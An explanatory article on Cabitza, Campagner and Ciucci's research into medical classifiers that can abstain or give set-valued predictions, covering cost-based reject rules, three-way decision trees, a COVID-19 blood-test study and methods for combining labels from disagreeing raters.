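# Federico Cabitza and Andrea Campagner on three-way decisions and cautious machine learning

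## The argument that medical AI should be able to say "I don't know"

Federico Cabitza and Andrea Campagner are computer scientists at the University of Milano-Bicocca who study how machine learning should handle uncertain medical data. Most of their joint papers on the subject have a third author, Davide Ciucci, from the same department. Ciucci supervised Campagner's doctoral thesis, and Cabitza co-supervised it. Since 2019 the three have argued that a program that helps with diagnosis should be allowed to give no diagnosis, or several possible ones, when the evidence is weak.

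The programs in question are classifiers, which assign a case, such as a scan or a set of blood results, to one of several classes, such as "disease" or "no disease". Developers train them on past cases that are already labelled. They treat those labels as correct and call them the ground truth. In medicine the labels often come from doctors, who are called raters in this role.

Most classifiers compute a score for each class and output the class with the highest score. If the scores are calibrated, a doctor can read them as probabilities, so about 30% of patients with a score of 0.3 for a disease have it. A cautious classifier can also abstain, outputting either no class or a short list of classes that probably includes the right one (a set-valued prediction).

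### Why a classifier might abstain

The argument starts from what doctors already do. Campagner, Cabitza and Ciucci (2019), in *Exploring Medical Data Classification with Three-Way Decision Trees*, describe two situations in which doctors hold back. Sometimes the evidence is too scarce or unreliable for a prudent decision, so the doctor monitors the patient and prescribes nothing for now. At other times, several doctors assess the same patient and cannot agree. The paper cites a 2012 comparison in which two facilities' readings of children's scans differed in almost half the cases. Hospitals usually settle such disagreements by majority vote, which removes the doubt from the record.

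An ordinary classifier cannot answer "I don't know". It converts each score into a label, so two patients with disease scores of 0.51 and 0.99 get the same output. Campagner and colleagues object that this conversion discards uncertainty that belongs to the patient's condition. They want doctors to be able to record what they think "with no need to hide their perplexities and uncertainties under the rug", and they want the software to be able to express uncertainty too.

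A system can also do harm by hiding its uncertainty. In his 2021–22 thesis, *Robust Learning Methods for Imprecise Data and Cautious Inference*, Campagner warns of automation bias, the habit of following a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. He also warns that users who have seen a system fail may stop listening to it altogether. A set-valued prediction, he writes, can nudge users "towards being more wary and cautious" and prompt them to look for more information.

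His example is a patient whose symptoms fit several diseases with conflicting treatments. A single confident diagnosis from the AI could lead to the wrong treatment, whereas a list of the candidate diseases would give the doctor a reason to order tests that distinguish between them, as in ordinary differential diagnosis.

Most of this argument is hard to dispute, but the last step is the weakest because it is a prediction about how people behave. A doctor might respond to an abstention by looking again, or might just find it annoying. Campagner concedes that researchers have rarely evaluated how useful such systems are in practice, and his group's tests with doctors came later.

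### When abstaining is worth its cost

Whether a system should abstain on a given case can partly be calculated. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for a recognition system that may decline to answer. In the simplest version, a correct answer carries no penalty, a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and an abstention carries a penalty of *c*. If the most likely class has probability *P*, the average penalty for answering is 1 − *P*, so the system should abstain whenever 1 − *P* is greater than *c*.

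With two classes, that means abstaining when the probability of disease lies between *c* and 1 − *c*. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of *c* = 0.2, where the system answers "yes" whenever the probability is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. If *c* exceeds one half, the system should never abstain, because even a coin toss has a lower expected loss.

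Yiyu Yao, a computer scientist at the University of Regina in Canada, reached a similar scheme by another route, in papers from 2009 onwards. He was working on rough set theory, a branch of mathematics for classes whose boundaries the available data cannot fully settle. Yao, in *Papers on three-way decisions and decision-theoretic rough sets (DTRS)*, describes three regions: a positive region where one accepts, a negative region where one rejects, and a boundary region where one abstains or defers the decision. Two thresholds, alpha and beta, separate the regions, and both follow from the costs. (The vocabulary is a trap. Engineers in Chow's tradition say "reject" when they mean "abstain", while in Yao's scheme a rejection is a definite no.)

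Separate thresholds matter in medicine because the two possible mistakes are rarely equally bad. Suppose that missing a disease costs 10, a false alarm costs 1, abstaining costs 0.6 and a correct answer costs nothing. Write *p* for the probability of disease. The average cost of each action is then:

| Probability of disease | Answer "no disease" (10*p*) | Answer "disease" (1 − *p*) | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
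| 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 0.20 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 6.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Abstaining is better than answering "no disease" when 10*p* exceeds 0.6, which means *p* is above 0.06. It is better than answering "disease" when 1 − *p* exceeds 0.6, which means *p* is below 0.40. So the classifier should abstain between 0.06 and 0.40, which are Yao's beta and alpha. For 100 patients who each have a 20% chance of disease, clearing everyone gives an expected loss of 200, treating everyone as ill gives 80, and sending everyone for further examination gives 60.

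The whole band lies below 50%. A patient with a 45% chance of disease gets the answer "disease", although she is more likely to be healthy, because a false alarm does little harm here.

The classifier should also never abstain if the loss from abstaining is more than about 0.91. At *p* = 1/11, or about 0.09, the two definite answers have the same expected loss, 0.91, and at every other probability one of them has a smaller loss. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, gives the usual condition that abstaining must have a greater loss than a correct answer and a smaller loss than an error. This condition is too loose when the errors have unequal losses. In the example, a loss of 0.95 is smaller than that of either mistake, but abstaining would still never be the best choice.

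The rule needs calibrated probabilities, which hospitals may not have. If a classifier gives a score of 0.05 to a group of patients of whom 12% are ill, the rule would clear them all, with an average loss of 1.2 per patient, twice the loss from abstaining.

The other is agreement on the costs, which affect the band a lot. If the cost of abstaining is 0.3, perhaps because the next step is a cheap blood test, the band runs from 0.03 to 0.70. If the cost is 0.8, the band runs only from 0.08 to 0.20. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*, a survey for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, note that setting this cost is not straightforward and depends heavily on context.

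They also describe two methods that don't require a developer to state how bad an error is. The developer can set the highest tolerable error rate among answered cases and have the system answer as many cases as possible, or set the coverage (the share of cases that get an answer) and make the error rate as low as possible. A clinic that knows how many scans its radiologists can re-read in a day could use the second method immediately, but it would still be making an unstated judgment about how bad a missed disease is.

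Some researchers use the data, rather than costs, to find a good abstention band. In *Machine learning with asymmetric abstention for biomedical decision-making* (2021), Gandouz, Holzmann and Heider compared a band centred on 0.5 with one that could shift up or down. They used logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, and measured success with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance.

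On 569 breast tumour samples, the coefficient was 0.925 without abstention, 0.951 with the centred band and 0.98 with the sliding band, which ran from 0.263 to 0.463 and left 4.3% of cases unanswered. On prostate cancer data, the centred band scored slightly higher than the sliding one (0.556 against 0.54) but left more cases unanswered (12.6% against 7%). These gains are probably overstated, because the search for the best band used the same test cases that produced the final figures. The search also gave no extra weight to missed cancers. The study supports the idea that the band need not be centred on one half, but it doesn't show where a hospital should set it.

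### What an abstention means

Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish three ways a system can say "I don't know." Some systems reject the case and give no answer, either because it lies near the border between two classes or because it looks unlike anything in the training data. One healthcare system, for example, withholds its prediction for patients younger than those it was trained on. Other systems defer to a human. Designers train these to estimate whether the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier, and can count the expert's time against deferring. A third group always gives some output but reports its uncertainty, with a probability or a set of possible classes.

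Cabitza and Campagner's proposals cover the first group and part of the third. Unlike deferral, neither proposal requires a model of the doctor's mistakes. The cost rule deals only with borderline cases. A classifier can assign a probability of 0.99 to its answer for a patient unlike any it was trained on, and the rule will accept it.

The philosopher Daniela Schuster has asked whether any of this amounts to suspending judgment in the way a person does. In *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024), she separates "attached" systems from "merged" ones. In the most common attached design, an ordinary classifier picks a class, and a second component blocks the answer if the certainty is below a threshold. Schuster argues that the classifier has by then already answered the medical question, and that the abstention only settles whether that answer is certain enough. In a merged system, the classifier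 learns abstaining as one of its outputs during training, typically because the designers penalize abstaining less than a mistake. In her view, only merged systems come close to suspending judgment.

The distinction between attached and merged systems affects what a doctor can learn from an abstention. An attached system can give no direct reason beyond low certainty, while a merged system can point to features of the case. Schuster cites an experiment by Thulasidasan and colleagues, who scrambled the labels of a tenth of their training images and smudged each of those images. The classifier learned to abstain on smudged images, and a heat map highlighted the smudge as the reason.

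Schuster counts a 2019 method by Campagner, Cabitza and Ciucci among the attached systems. This may be an advantage for a hospital, since staff can move a threshold without retraining the model when costs change. A set-valued prediction also addresses part of her complaint, because a list of two diseases gives the doctor more information than a refusal.

### Objections

When a classifier abstains, the doctor must still decide, but the doctor can look at the case again or order a CT scan or a biopsy. In *Machine Learning with Abstention for Automated Liver Disease Diagnosis* (2018), a classifier abstained on seven test cases. A radiologist who had not seen the original labels then diagnosed the seven again and disagreed with the labels on three. The result is suggestive, but three in seven means little without the rate of disagreement for cases that the classifier did answer.

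The reply fails when there is no time for another test. Ruggieri and Pugnana say that abstaining can itself do harm in some settings, such as medical emergencies, where they would prefer an answer with its uncertainty stated. In the terms of the example, the penalty for abstaining in an emergency is greater than 0.91.

Abstentions also create extra work, sometimes a lot of it. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) compares them to a general practitioner's referral of an unclear case, which avoids a possibly catastrophic error but takes extra time and money. In *Why I'm not Answering* (2020), a classifier for cancer pathology reports abstained on as many as 38.75% of reports in one task. It was no more accurate on the reports it answered than an ordinary classifier was on the same reports, so it was mainly useful for picking out confusing reports.

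A machine that leaves doctors 39% of the reports saves them a great deal of labour if they used to read every report, but adds to their work if a machine used to handle them all.

A system's abstentions have to fall on the right cases, because any system can lower its error rate by skipping the hard ones. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026), on heart rhythms recorded by public defibrillators, shows a fair way to check. It made four rival rules abstain on exactly as many recordings as its own method, then compared errors on the rest. The new method had the lowest error rate in all twelve test conditions, and the best rival's error rate was 2.7% to 10.9% higher. A classifier's accuracy on the cases it answers is not enough to show that it would pass this kind of test.

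The fairness objection is harder to answer. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite 2021 work by Jones and colleagues, which found that abstention can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between social groups. Patients whose cases the system declines may also get a delayed decision, or none. One reply is that forcing an answer would give these patients more errors instead of delays, and that developers can measure both errors and delays by group. But this doesn't help groups that are poorly represented in the training data, because they are worse off whether or not the system abstains.

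The strongest objection is that a probability score already shows doubt. A doctor who sees 0.35 can weigh it against what she knows about the patient, whereas from an abstention in the worked example she learns only that the figure is between 0.06 and 0.40. Campagner and colleagues answer that developers usually turn the scores into a single class, but developers could simply display the score instead. Poor calibration doesn't answer the objection either, because thresholds applied to a poorly calibrated score are affected by the same errors.

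The remaining claim is that people handle a plain "I don't know" better than a number, and there is a little evidence for it. Ruggieri and Pugnana describe a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people using a risk-assessment tool could not judge how accurate it was and did not adjust their trust to its performance. The survey found only one study of how an abstaining system affects the people who use it, by Bondi and colleagues in 2022. In that study, people's performance could improve when the system told them it was deferring to them and hid its own prediction.

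## The first abstaining classifiers, 2019 and 2020

The group's first abstaining classifier was a decision tree. A decision tree sorts patients by one measurement at a time, such as age (over 60 or not), until each patient reaches an end point, or leaf, which gives the tree's answer. Doctors use similar flow charts, so they can read a tree and check it. Campagner and Ciucci devised a version that could abstain in 2018, and a year later they tested it with Cabitza on hospital data.

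### How the three-way decision tree works

To build an ordinary tree, the algorithm tries many questions and keeps the one that produces the least mixed groups. A common measure of mixing is Gini impurity, the chance that two patients drawn at random with replacement from a group belong to different classes. A group of eight ill and two healthy patients has an impurity of 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.32. The algorithm then repeats the search inside each group.

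Campagner and colleagues adapted this measure for cases labelled "uncertain". Suppose a group has six ill patients, two healthy ones and two uncertain ones. If both uncertain patients are ill, the impurity is 0.32. If both are healthy, it is 0.48. The algorithm takes the midpoint of the lowest and highest possible values, here 0.40, and uses it to compare questions.

At a leaf, the tree finds the more common class and calculates its share of the training cases there, counting each uncertain case as half. In the example, "ill" gets six plus half of two, or seven out of ten. The tree answers "ill" if 0.7 reaches a threshold set in advance, and abstains otherwise. A leaf with only uncertain cases has a share of 0.5, so the tree abstains there at any threshold above 0.5. "Uncertain" means that the patient belongs to one of the two classes but nobody knows which, so the tree never treats it as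 a third class.

The whole tree uses one threshold. Unlike Yao's rule, this simple version gives equal weight to a missed disease and a false alarm, though the 2018 version can weight them differently. With two classes, the larger share is always at least one half, so the tree never abstains if the threshold is below 0.5.

### The test on joint-replacement patients

The data came from a registry at the Galeazzi Orthopaedic Institute in Milan and covered 462 joint replacement patients. The tree used nine facts known before the operation, including age, sex, body mass index and pain, to predict whether a patient's score on a standard mental health questionnaire would be lower six months later. The score was lower for 80 patients and the same or higher for 382.

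A program that predicted a good outcome for everyone would be right 83% of the time. Campagner and colleagues therefore relied on balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates in the two classes, on which that program would score only 0.50. They compared the tree with seven standard algorithms:

| Classifier | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy | Cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way tree, threshold 0.7 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 50% |
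| Three-way tree, threshold 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 100% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.72 | 0.82 | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.73 | 100% |
| Support vector machine | 0.70 | 0.74 | 100% |
| Neural network | 0.67 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Gradient boosting | 0.65 | 0.85 | 100% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.64 | 0.83 | 100% |
| K-nearest neighbours | 0.62 | 0.82 | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.2, the tree cannot abstain and only ties with naive Bayes. It leads when it abstains on half the patients. All the figures may also be a little high, because the researchers used the same rounds of testing to choose each algorithm's settings and to score it.

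In the counts behind the table, the tree without abstention recognised about 44 of the 80 patients who got worse (about 55%) and predicted a good outcome for the other 36. With abstention, it recognised 43, predicted a good outcome for 7, and gave no answer for 30. So abstention prevented most of the wrong predictions of a good outcome but didn't help the tree find more of the patients at risk. The tree also gave no answer for 200 of the 382 patients who did well.

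Those 200 made up 87% of the unanswered cases, so predicting a good outcome for every unanswered patient would have been more accurate than the tree was on the patients it did answer (81%). This happened because training gave extra weight to the rarer class. The weighting pushed the tree's shares away from the real frequencies, so a doctor couldn't read them as probabilities.

A second test included uncertain labels in the training data. The researchers marked 115 patients as uncertain because their scores had changed by 6.24 points or less in either direction. Of the rest, 37 had clearly got worse and 310 had clearly improved. The uncertainty came from this cut-off rather than from doctors' doubts about the patients. The comparison method was label propagation, which spreads known labels to similar unlabelled cases.

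The tree has the higher published balanced accuracy, 0.84 on the 87% of cases it classified against 0.78 for label propagation, but the scoring merges uncertain patients with each class in turn. The tree has no advantage when only patients with a definite label are counted. Of those it classified, it was right about 13 of the 31 who had got worse and 212 of the 269 who had improved, a balanced accuracy of 0.60. Label propagation classified every patient and was right about 9 of the 37 who had got worse and 309 of the 310 who had improved, a balanced accuracy of 0.62.

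### Turning any classifier into a cautious one

Later in 2019 the three researchers extended abstention to any classifier that produces a probability for each class. With more than two classes, the classifier can name a few candidates, and it needs a rule for how many. A fixed cost for abstaining doesn't work, because adding another class to the list is then free and the best list always contains every class. Their solution was a penalty that grows with the size of the set:

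loss of a set = (cost of an error × probability of the classes left out) + (size penalty × probability of the classes included)

The classifier outputs the set with the lowest loss, or the smallest of these sets if several tie. A single class has no size penalty, so its loss is only the expected penalty for being wrong.

Campagner and Cabitza worked through an example in a paper with Berjano and Ciucci (2021). A classifier gives five classes the scores 0.2, 0.3, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.25. An error costs 1, and the penalty is the set size minus 1, divided by 5. For the set {2, 5}, the classes left out have a total probability of 0.45. The penalty of 0.2 applies to the remaining 0.55 and adds 0.11, so the loss is 0.56. The last column below repeats the calculation with the penalty divided by 4 instead:

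| Output | Probability left out | Loss, dividing by 5 | Loss, dividing by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {2} | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| {2, 5} | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| {1, 2, 5} | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| {1, 2, 3, 5} | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| All five | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

An ordinary classifier would output class 2, with a 70% chance of being wrong. The cautious one outputs {1, 2, 5}, which has a 75% chance of containing the right class if the scores are calibrated.

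The result depends on the divisor, though. Ciucci's lecture slides, *Cautious learning*, use the same scores but divide by 4, and the output becomes {2, 5}, which is one candidate fewer for the same case. If the candidates were diseases, a doctor couldn't tell whether the missing one was implausible or had been narrowly excluded by the cost of including it. Ciucci lists the arbitrary choice of cost weights as a problem for the group's tree.

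Neither penalty suits a yes-or-no diagnosis. With two classes, dividing by the number of classes gives a penalty of one half. Abstaining then never beats the better of the two answers, so a developer has to choose a smaller penalty.

The calculation is quick if all errors carry the same penalty. The classifier only has to sort the classes by probability and compare the sets containing the top one, the top two, and so on. With 40 classes, that means 40 candidate sets instead of about a trillion.

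The group also built abstention into random forests, which combine many decision trees trained on different random samples of the data. Each tree may vote for a set of classes, and the forest divides that vote equally among them. If five trees out of ten vote for disease A, three for "A or B" and two for B, then A gets 0.65 and B gets 0.35. The forest then applies the set-valued loss to these totals as before.

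Ciucci's slides report a comparison on six public benchmark datasets and the joint-replacement data. The three-way random forest had the best average rank, 2.14, against 4.86 for an ordinary random forest. The comparison found no significant difference among the cost rule, the purpose-built algorithms and a much simpler rule that lists every class whose score is close to the highest. The simpler rule also has fewer parameters to set, so it is hard to see what the more elaborate methods add.

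### Doubt in the data and doubt in the output

By 2020 the group had two kinds of method, and Campagner, Cabitza and Ciucci (2020) described both within one framework in *The three-way-in and three-way-out framework*. "Three-way-in" means learning from partially labelled data, where some training cases have several possible labels. "Three-way-out" means learning a classifier that can abstain. A system can do either without the other. The tree in the first hospital test learned from definite labels but could abstain. A classifier trained on uncertain labels might still give every patient a single firm answer.

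A doctor can respond to an uncertain output by ordering another test for that patient, but when the training labels are uncertain, the developer has to decide what the classifier should learn from them, and an error there can affect every future patient.

In a review of the field the same year, the three authors further divided uncertain input into missing measurements, imprecise labels, and conflicting labels from several raters. They found plenty of work on missing measurements but wrote that machine learning researchers had largely ignored conflicting labels.

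They also found that researchers seldom thought about evaluation. Most papers scored three-way methods by accuracy alone, as if they were ordinary classifiers. They wanted tests of how much uncertainty a method removes and how well it performs as raters disagree more. The criticism was fair, and it also applied to their own 2019 experiments, which compared ordinary and abstaining classifiers by accuracy on the cases each one answered.

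### Detecting COVID-19 from blood tests

During the COVID-19 pandemic, the group found a more urgent use for abstention. In early 2020, Italy was short of the chemicals and laboratories needed for swab tests, and each swab took hours to process. Routine blood tests cost about a fifth as much and usually gave results within 30 minutes. In *Detection of COVID-19 Infection from Routine Blood Exams with Machine Learning*, Brinati, Campagner and colleagues (2020) asked whether a classifier could identify infected patients from these blood results. Cabitza was the senior author.

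The study used 279 patients who came to the emergency room of the San Raffaele Hospital in Milan with symptoms between late February and mid-March. The swab was positive for 177 and negative for 102. The researchers trained seven ordinary classifiers and a three-way random forest, which abstained when neither class's score passed its threshold. They held back a fifth of the patients, about 56 people, for a final test:

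| | Ordinary random forest | Three-way random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Cases answered | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 86% |
| Sensitivity (infected patients identified) | 92% | 95% |
| Specificity (uninfected patients identified) | 65% | 75% |

The ordinary forest made about 10 mistakes on 56 patients. The three-way forest classified about 39 of them, with 5 or 6 mistakes, and left the other 17 for a swab or a chest X-ray. That might be a good trade-off for a busy emergency room, but 56 patients are too few to tell. In repeated tests on different splits of the data, the 95% interval for accuracy was 83% to 89% for the three-way forest and 71% to 86% for the ordinary one.

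Brinati and colleagues listed the small sample and the swab test as limitations. The swab may miss up to a fifth of infections, so some of the classifier's apparent errors could be correct. The team presented the work as a feasibility study and planned tests in other hospitals.

### Why accuracy on answered cases is flattering

The 86% and the 82% cover different groups of patients. When the three-way forest answers, it gives the class with the higher score, as an ordinary forest with the same scores would. Abstaining withholds some answers without changing the rest, so any gain in accuracy comes from which patients are left out of the calculation.

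If the ordinary forest was right for 73% of the patients that the three-way forest skipped, it was right for 86% of the others, the same as the three-way forest. The four-point gain is what one would expect if the skipped patients were somewhat harder than average to diagnose. Abstaining on harder patients is useful, but it does not make the forest better at diagnosing the rest.

Sensitivity has the same weakness. The three-way forest's 95% sensitivity leaves out infected patients on whom it abstained, so the share of infections caught would be lower if a hospital sent those patients home. The figure is meaningful only if every abstention leads to another test.

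A fair report of an abstaining classifier's results would therefore give its coverage (the share of cases it answered), its accuracy on those cases, and the accuracy an ordinary classifier would have had on the rest. It would also compare different abstention rules at the same coverage, as the defibrillator study did.

### Two designs from 2026

The 2019 tree does not account for how close a patient's value is to a cut-off. If the tree splits on whether a blood value exceeds 25, patients at 26 and 90 take the same branch and may reach the same leaf. Smits (2026), in *Ternary Decision Trees with Locally-Adaptive Uncertainty Zones*, puts a zone of uncertainty around the cut-off at every split. If the zone runs from 22 to 28, a patient at 26 goes down both branches, and the tree blends the two predictions, weighting the lower branch by one third and the upper by two thirds. Smits's tree flags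 the result as uncertain but always assigns a class.

The width of each zone depends on the training data, so it can vary from question to question. In the version Smits recommends, the zone reaches from the cut-off to the nearest training case on the wrong side. Across 71 datasets, an ordinary tree was right 72.2% of the time, and this version was right on 74.0% of unflagged cases while flagging 16.7% of all cases. Another version reached 76.2% but flagged 71% of cases. Smits advises against it because it gets its high score by keeping only the easiest cases.

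The classifiers can also flag the wrong cases. On German credit records, the recommended version was right on 68% of the cases it left unflagged and, by the same figures, on about 75% of those it flagged. On mammography data, a third version raised accuracy from 98.4% to 99.2% by flagging about 11% of cases. But only 2.3% of cases in the dataset were positive, and macro F1, which weights both classes equally, fell from 0.775 to 0.764.

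*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a language model that treats "insufficient evidence" as a separate class. The model reads short texts and has no clinical role. It learns from about 419,000 examples labelled "yes", "no" or "to be determined". For instance, a text saying that a manager approved one project doesn't establish that the manager approved them all, so the correct label is "to be determined". Abstaining is the right answer in such cases, unlike in the 2019 tree, where an uncertain case had a hidden right answer. Schuster calls this kind of design a merged system.

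This design makes the score less misleading, because abstentions are marked right or wrong and every case is counted. The model was right on 82.6% of 44,597 test cases. It did worst on the new abstention class, giving a definite answer in about 20% of the cases where it should have abstained.

Chandrasekaran compares the three-class model with one that must output yes or no, and which therefore fails on the one-third of test cases whose right answer is neither. This doesn't show that learning to abstain works better than a threshold. A fair test would use a yes-or-no model that abstains when its confidence is low. Adding a confidence threshold to the three-class model also helped. Withholding the least certain 10% of its outputs raised its average score across the three classes (macro F1) from 0.825 to 0.863 on the rest.

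## Training on labels from doctors who disagree: the 2021 ground truthing paper

Abstaining on a doubtful case does not correct the labels a classifier learned from, and medical labels are often unreliable. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists checked the labels of 120 images from two public chest X-ray collections. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021), in *Is AI Ground Truth Really ‘True’?*, followed managers at a large US hospital as they evaluated five AI tools. All five had scored well against labels from qualified experts, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them. Looking for the reason, the managers found that the labels hid a lot of uncertainty.

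If several doctors label each case, the developer can see where they disagree, but must then turn their votes into something a classifier can learn from. In *Ground truthing from multi-rater labeling with three-way decision and possibility theory* (2021), Campagner and Ciucci call any rule for doing this a "reduction". They wrote the paper with Cabitza and two researchers from the Hans Knöll Institute in Jena, Carl-Magnus Svensson and Marc Thilo Figge.

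### Five ways to combine the votes

Suppose five raters look at a scan and vote 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, where 1 means disease. The majority reduction gives the label 0 and drops the two dissenting votes. The probabilistic reduction keeps the vote shares, 3/5 for class 0 and 2/5 for class 1.

The possibilistic reduction divides each class's votes by the votes for the most popular class, which gives 1 for class 0 and 2/3 for class 1. The result is a possibility distribution, a set of scores for how plausible each class is. The most plausible class always scores 1, and the scores need not add up to 1.

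The three-way reduction applies Yao's idea to the label itself. In the paper's example, a class needs four of the five votes to become a firm label. If no class gets four, the reduction keeps every class with at least two votes, so this scan gets the set {0, 1}.

Campagner and colleagues also measure how much information about the votes each rule loses. They count the vote patterns that would have produced the same target, subtract one, and divide by the number of possible patterns minus one. Five raters can vote in 32 ways, and 16 of those give a majority for 0, so the majority rule's loss is 15/31.

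| Reduction | Target for votes 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | Information loss | Loss for a 4–1 vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0 | 15/31 | 15/31 |
| Probabilistic | 3/5 and 2/5 | 9/31 | 4/31 |
| Possibilistic | 1 and 2/3 | 9/31 | 4/31 |
| Three-way | {0, 1} | 19/31 | 5/31 |

(The paper prints slightly higher values for some of these, such as 10/31 for 9/31, because it forgets to subtract the one.)

On the contested scan, the three-way rule loses more information than a majority vote, because {0, 1} doesn't show which side was ahead. On a 4–1 vote it loses less, because a firm label means that at least four raters agreed. The measure only covers how much of the vote can be reconstructed, not which target is best for training.

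The fifth rule, the overwhelming majority reduction, also gives a firm label above a threshold. Below it, the rule assigns each class a probability based on how often raters are thought to make mistakes. If raters are wrong 20% of the time, the formula in the definition gives the contested scan 50.4% for class 0 and 49.6% for class 1, almost the same as under the three-way rule. A different formula, which the paper uses for its error bounds, gives 80% and 20%.

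### Learning from uncertain targets

Most learning algorithms expect one label per case. The paper gets round this by generating many versions of the training data:

1. For each case, draw a label at random, using the probabilities in its target.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on the resulting labels.
3. Repeat with new draws.
4. For a new patient, let all the classifiers vote.

Under the three-way rule, the two labels in {0, 1} are equally likely. A possibility distribution must first be converted to probabilities. If class 0 scores 1 and class 1 scores 2/3, class 0 receives the difference of 1/3, and the two classes split the remaining 2/3 equally. The resulting probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, which favour the majority more than the raw vote shares of 60% and 40% do.

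Across 100 versions of the data, the three-way rule would label the contested scan 0 in about 50 and 1 in the rest, so the scan's influence roughly cancels out. A scan with a clear majority gets the same label every time, so the classifiers learn mainly from the clear cases.

The final vote still produces one class for every patient. A close vote among the classifiers could have been a reason to abstain, but the experiments did not include this option.

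### The experiments

The only human disagreement in the experiments came from the labels on 617 microscope images of possible circulating tumour cells, which are cancer cells travelling in the blood. For *Automated Classification of Circulating Tumor Cells and the Impact of Interobsever Variability* (2015), Svensson, Hübler and Figge had asked 11 people to label the images. Some were experts and others were identifying such cells for the first time, so this was not a panel of doctors. All 11 agreed on 365 images. Two people who always answered "no" when unsure found 221 and 223 tumour cells, while the other nine each found between 281 and 354.

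Campagner and colleagues found few public datasets with several raters, so they simulated the others they needed. They used 11 decision trees as raters for 699 breast tumour cases and 768 diabetes cases. They also generated synthetic datasets of 1,000 cases with 21 raters, some of whom were right about 95% of the time while the others guessed.

They trained random forests on the labels of different numbers of raters. For the tumour cells, they tested only on images that all 11 raters had labelled the same way. For the other datasets they used the original or known labels. These are the accuracies with the most raters:

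| Dataset | Raters | Majority | Overwhelming majority | Three-way | Possibilistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour cells | 9 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Diabetes | 9 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Synthetic, 10% guessing | 19 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Synthetic, 25% guessing | 19 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic, 50% guessing | 19 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.71 |

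The alternatives match or beat the majority rule in every row. They do not differ significantly from one another, so the results give no reason to prefer either possibility theory or three-way decisions over the other. The comparison omits the simplest alternative, the probabilistic reduction.

Accuracy also rose with the number of raters. On the tumour cells, it was 0.80 under every rule when there was one rater. The three-way rule reached 0.88 with three raters, while the majority rule reached 0.87 with nine. Campagner and colleagues conclude that the common practice of using one or three raters can seriously damage a classifier.

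They support this by calculating how many raters it takes to be 95% sure that a majority vote makes no mistake in 771 cases. That standard is very strict. Three independent raters who are each right 90% of the time would produce a wrong majority in 2.8% of cases, or about 22 of the 771, and many classifiers can tolerate that error rate.

In another respect the calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Svensson and colleagues calculated that if all the tumour-cell images had been equally likely to divide the 11 raters, the raters would have agreed unanimously on about 259 of them, but they did so on 365. The disagreement was concentrated on a smaller group of difficult images, and adding raters helps less with those.

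### Where the gains came from

The methods compared differed in their models as well as their labels. The majority rule had one random forest, while each of its rivals had a collection of forests that voted. The authors suggest that this may explain the rivals' better results. A fairer test would have given the majority rule as many forests.

The results with one rater are a partial check. With only one rater, all the rules give the same labels and all the accuracies are equal, so extra forests seem to add little when they all learn from the same labels.

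But better labels don't explain the breast cancer result either. The nine raters' agreement was 0.97 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect, so no more than about 3% of cases can have had three or more dissenters. The majority and three-way rules could have given different labels only in those cases, and it is hard to see how so few could raise accuracy by four points.

The synthetic results are odd too. If half the raters guess and the other half are right 95% of the time, a majority of 19 independent raters will be right in about 99% of cases. Labels that good should barely reduce a classifier's accuracy, yet the accuracy of the majority rule fell from 0.88 to 0.61 as the share of guessers rose from 10% to 50%. The figures don't fit the procedure the paper describes, so the possibilistic rule's ten-point lead in the last row deserves little weight.

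The remaining gain, four points, was on the tumour cells. In the 2015 study, an ordinary random forest scored 0.98 on unanimous images after training on other unanimous images. It scored 0.94 when it trained only on contested images, each labelled by a randomly chosen rater. Both figures are higher than the best reductions' 0.91 in 2021. The earlier forest had more trees and used different features of the images, and these differences may have mattered more than the reduction.

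The paper's confidence intervals make the gain look more certain than it is. They are as narrow as plus or minus 0.01 with nine raters, but they only measure how much the accuracy varies with which nine of the 11 raters supplied the labels, and any two such groups share at least seven people. They don't measure how much the accuracy would vary with new patients.

Testing only on unanimous images also leaves out the cases that the method is meant to help with, so it can't show that a classifier handles disagreement well. There is a good reason to leave them out, because a test on contested images can hardly distinguish a good classifier from a bad one. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had labelled, and compared the majority label with the answers of three other radiologists. The three matched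 the majority label 95% of the time when the first five nearly all agreed, but only 63% of the time when the five had split three to two, where guessing would score 50%.

Campagner and colleagues also left out methods developed for crowdsourcing, which estimate each rater's reliability and give more weight to the better raters. They argued that these methods beat a majority vote only with large numbers of raters, usually more than 50.

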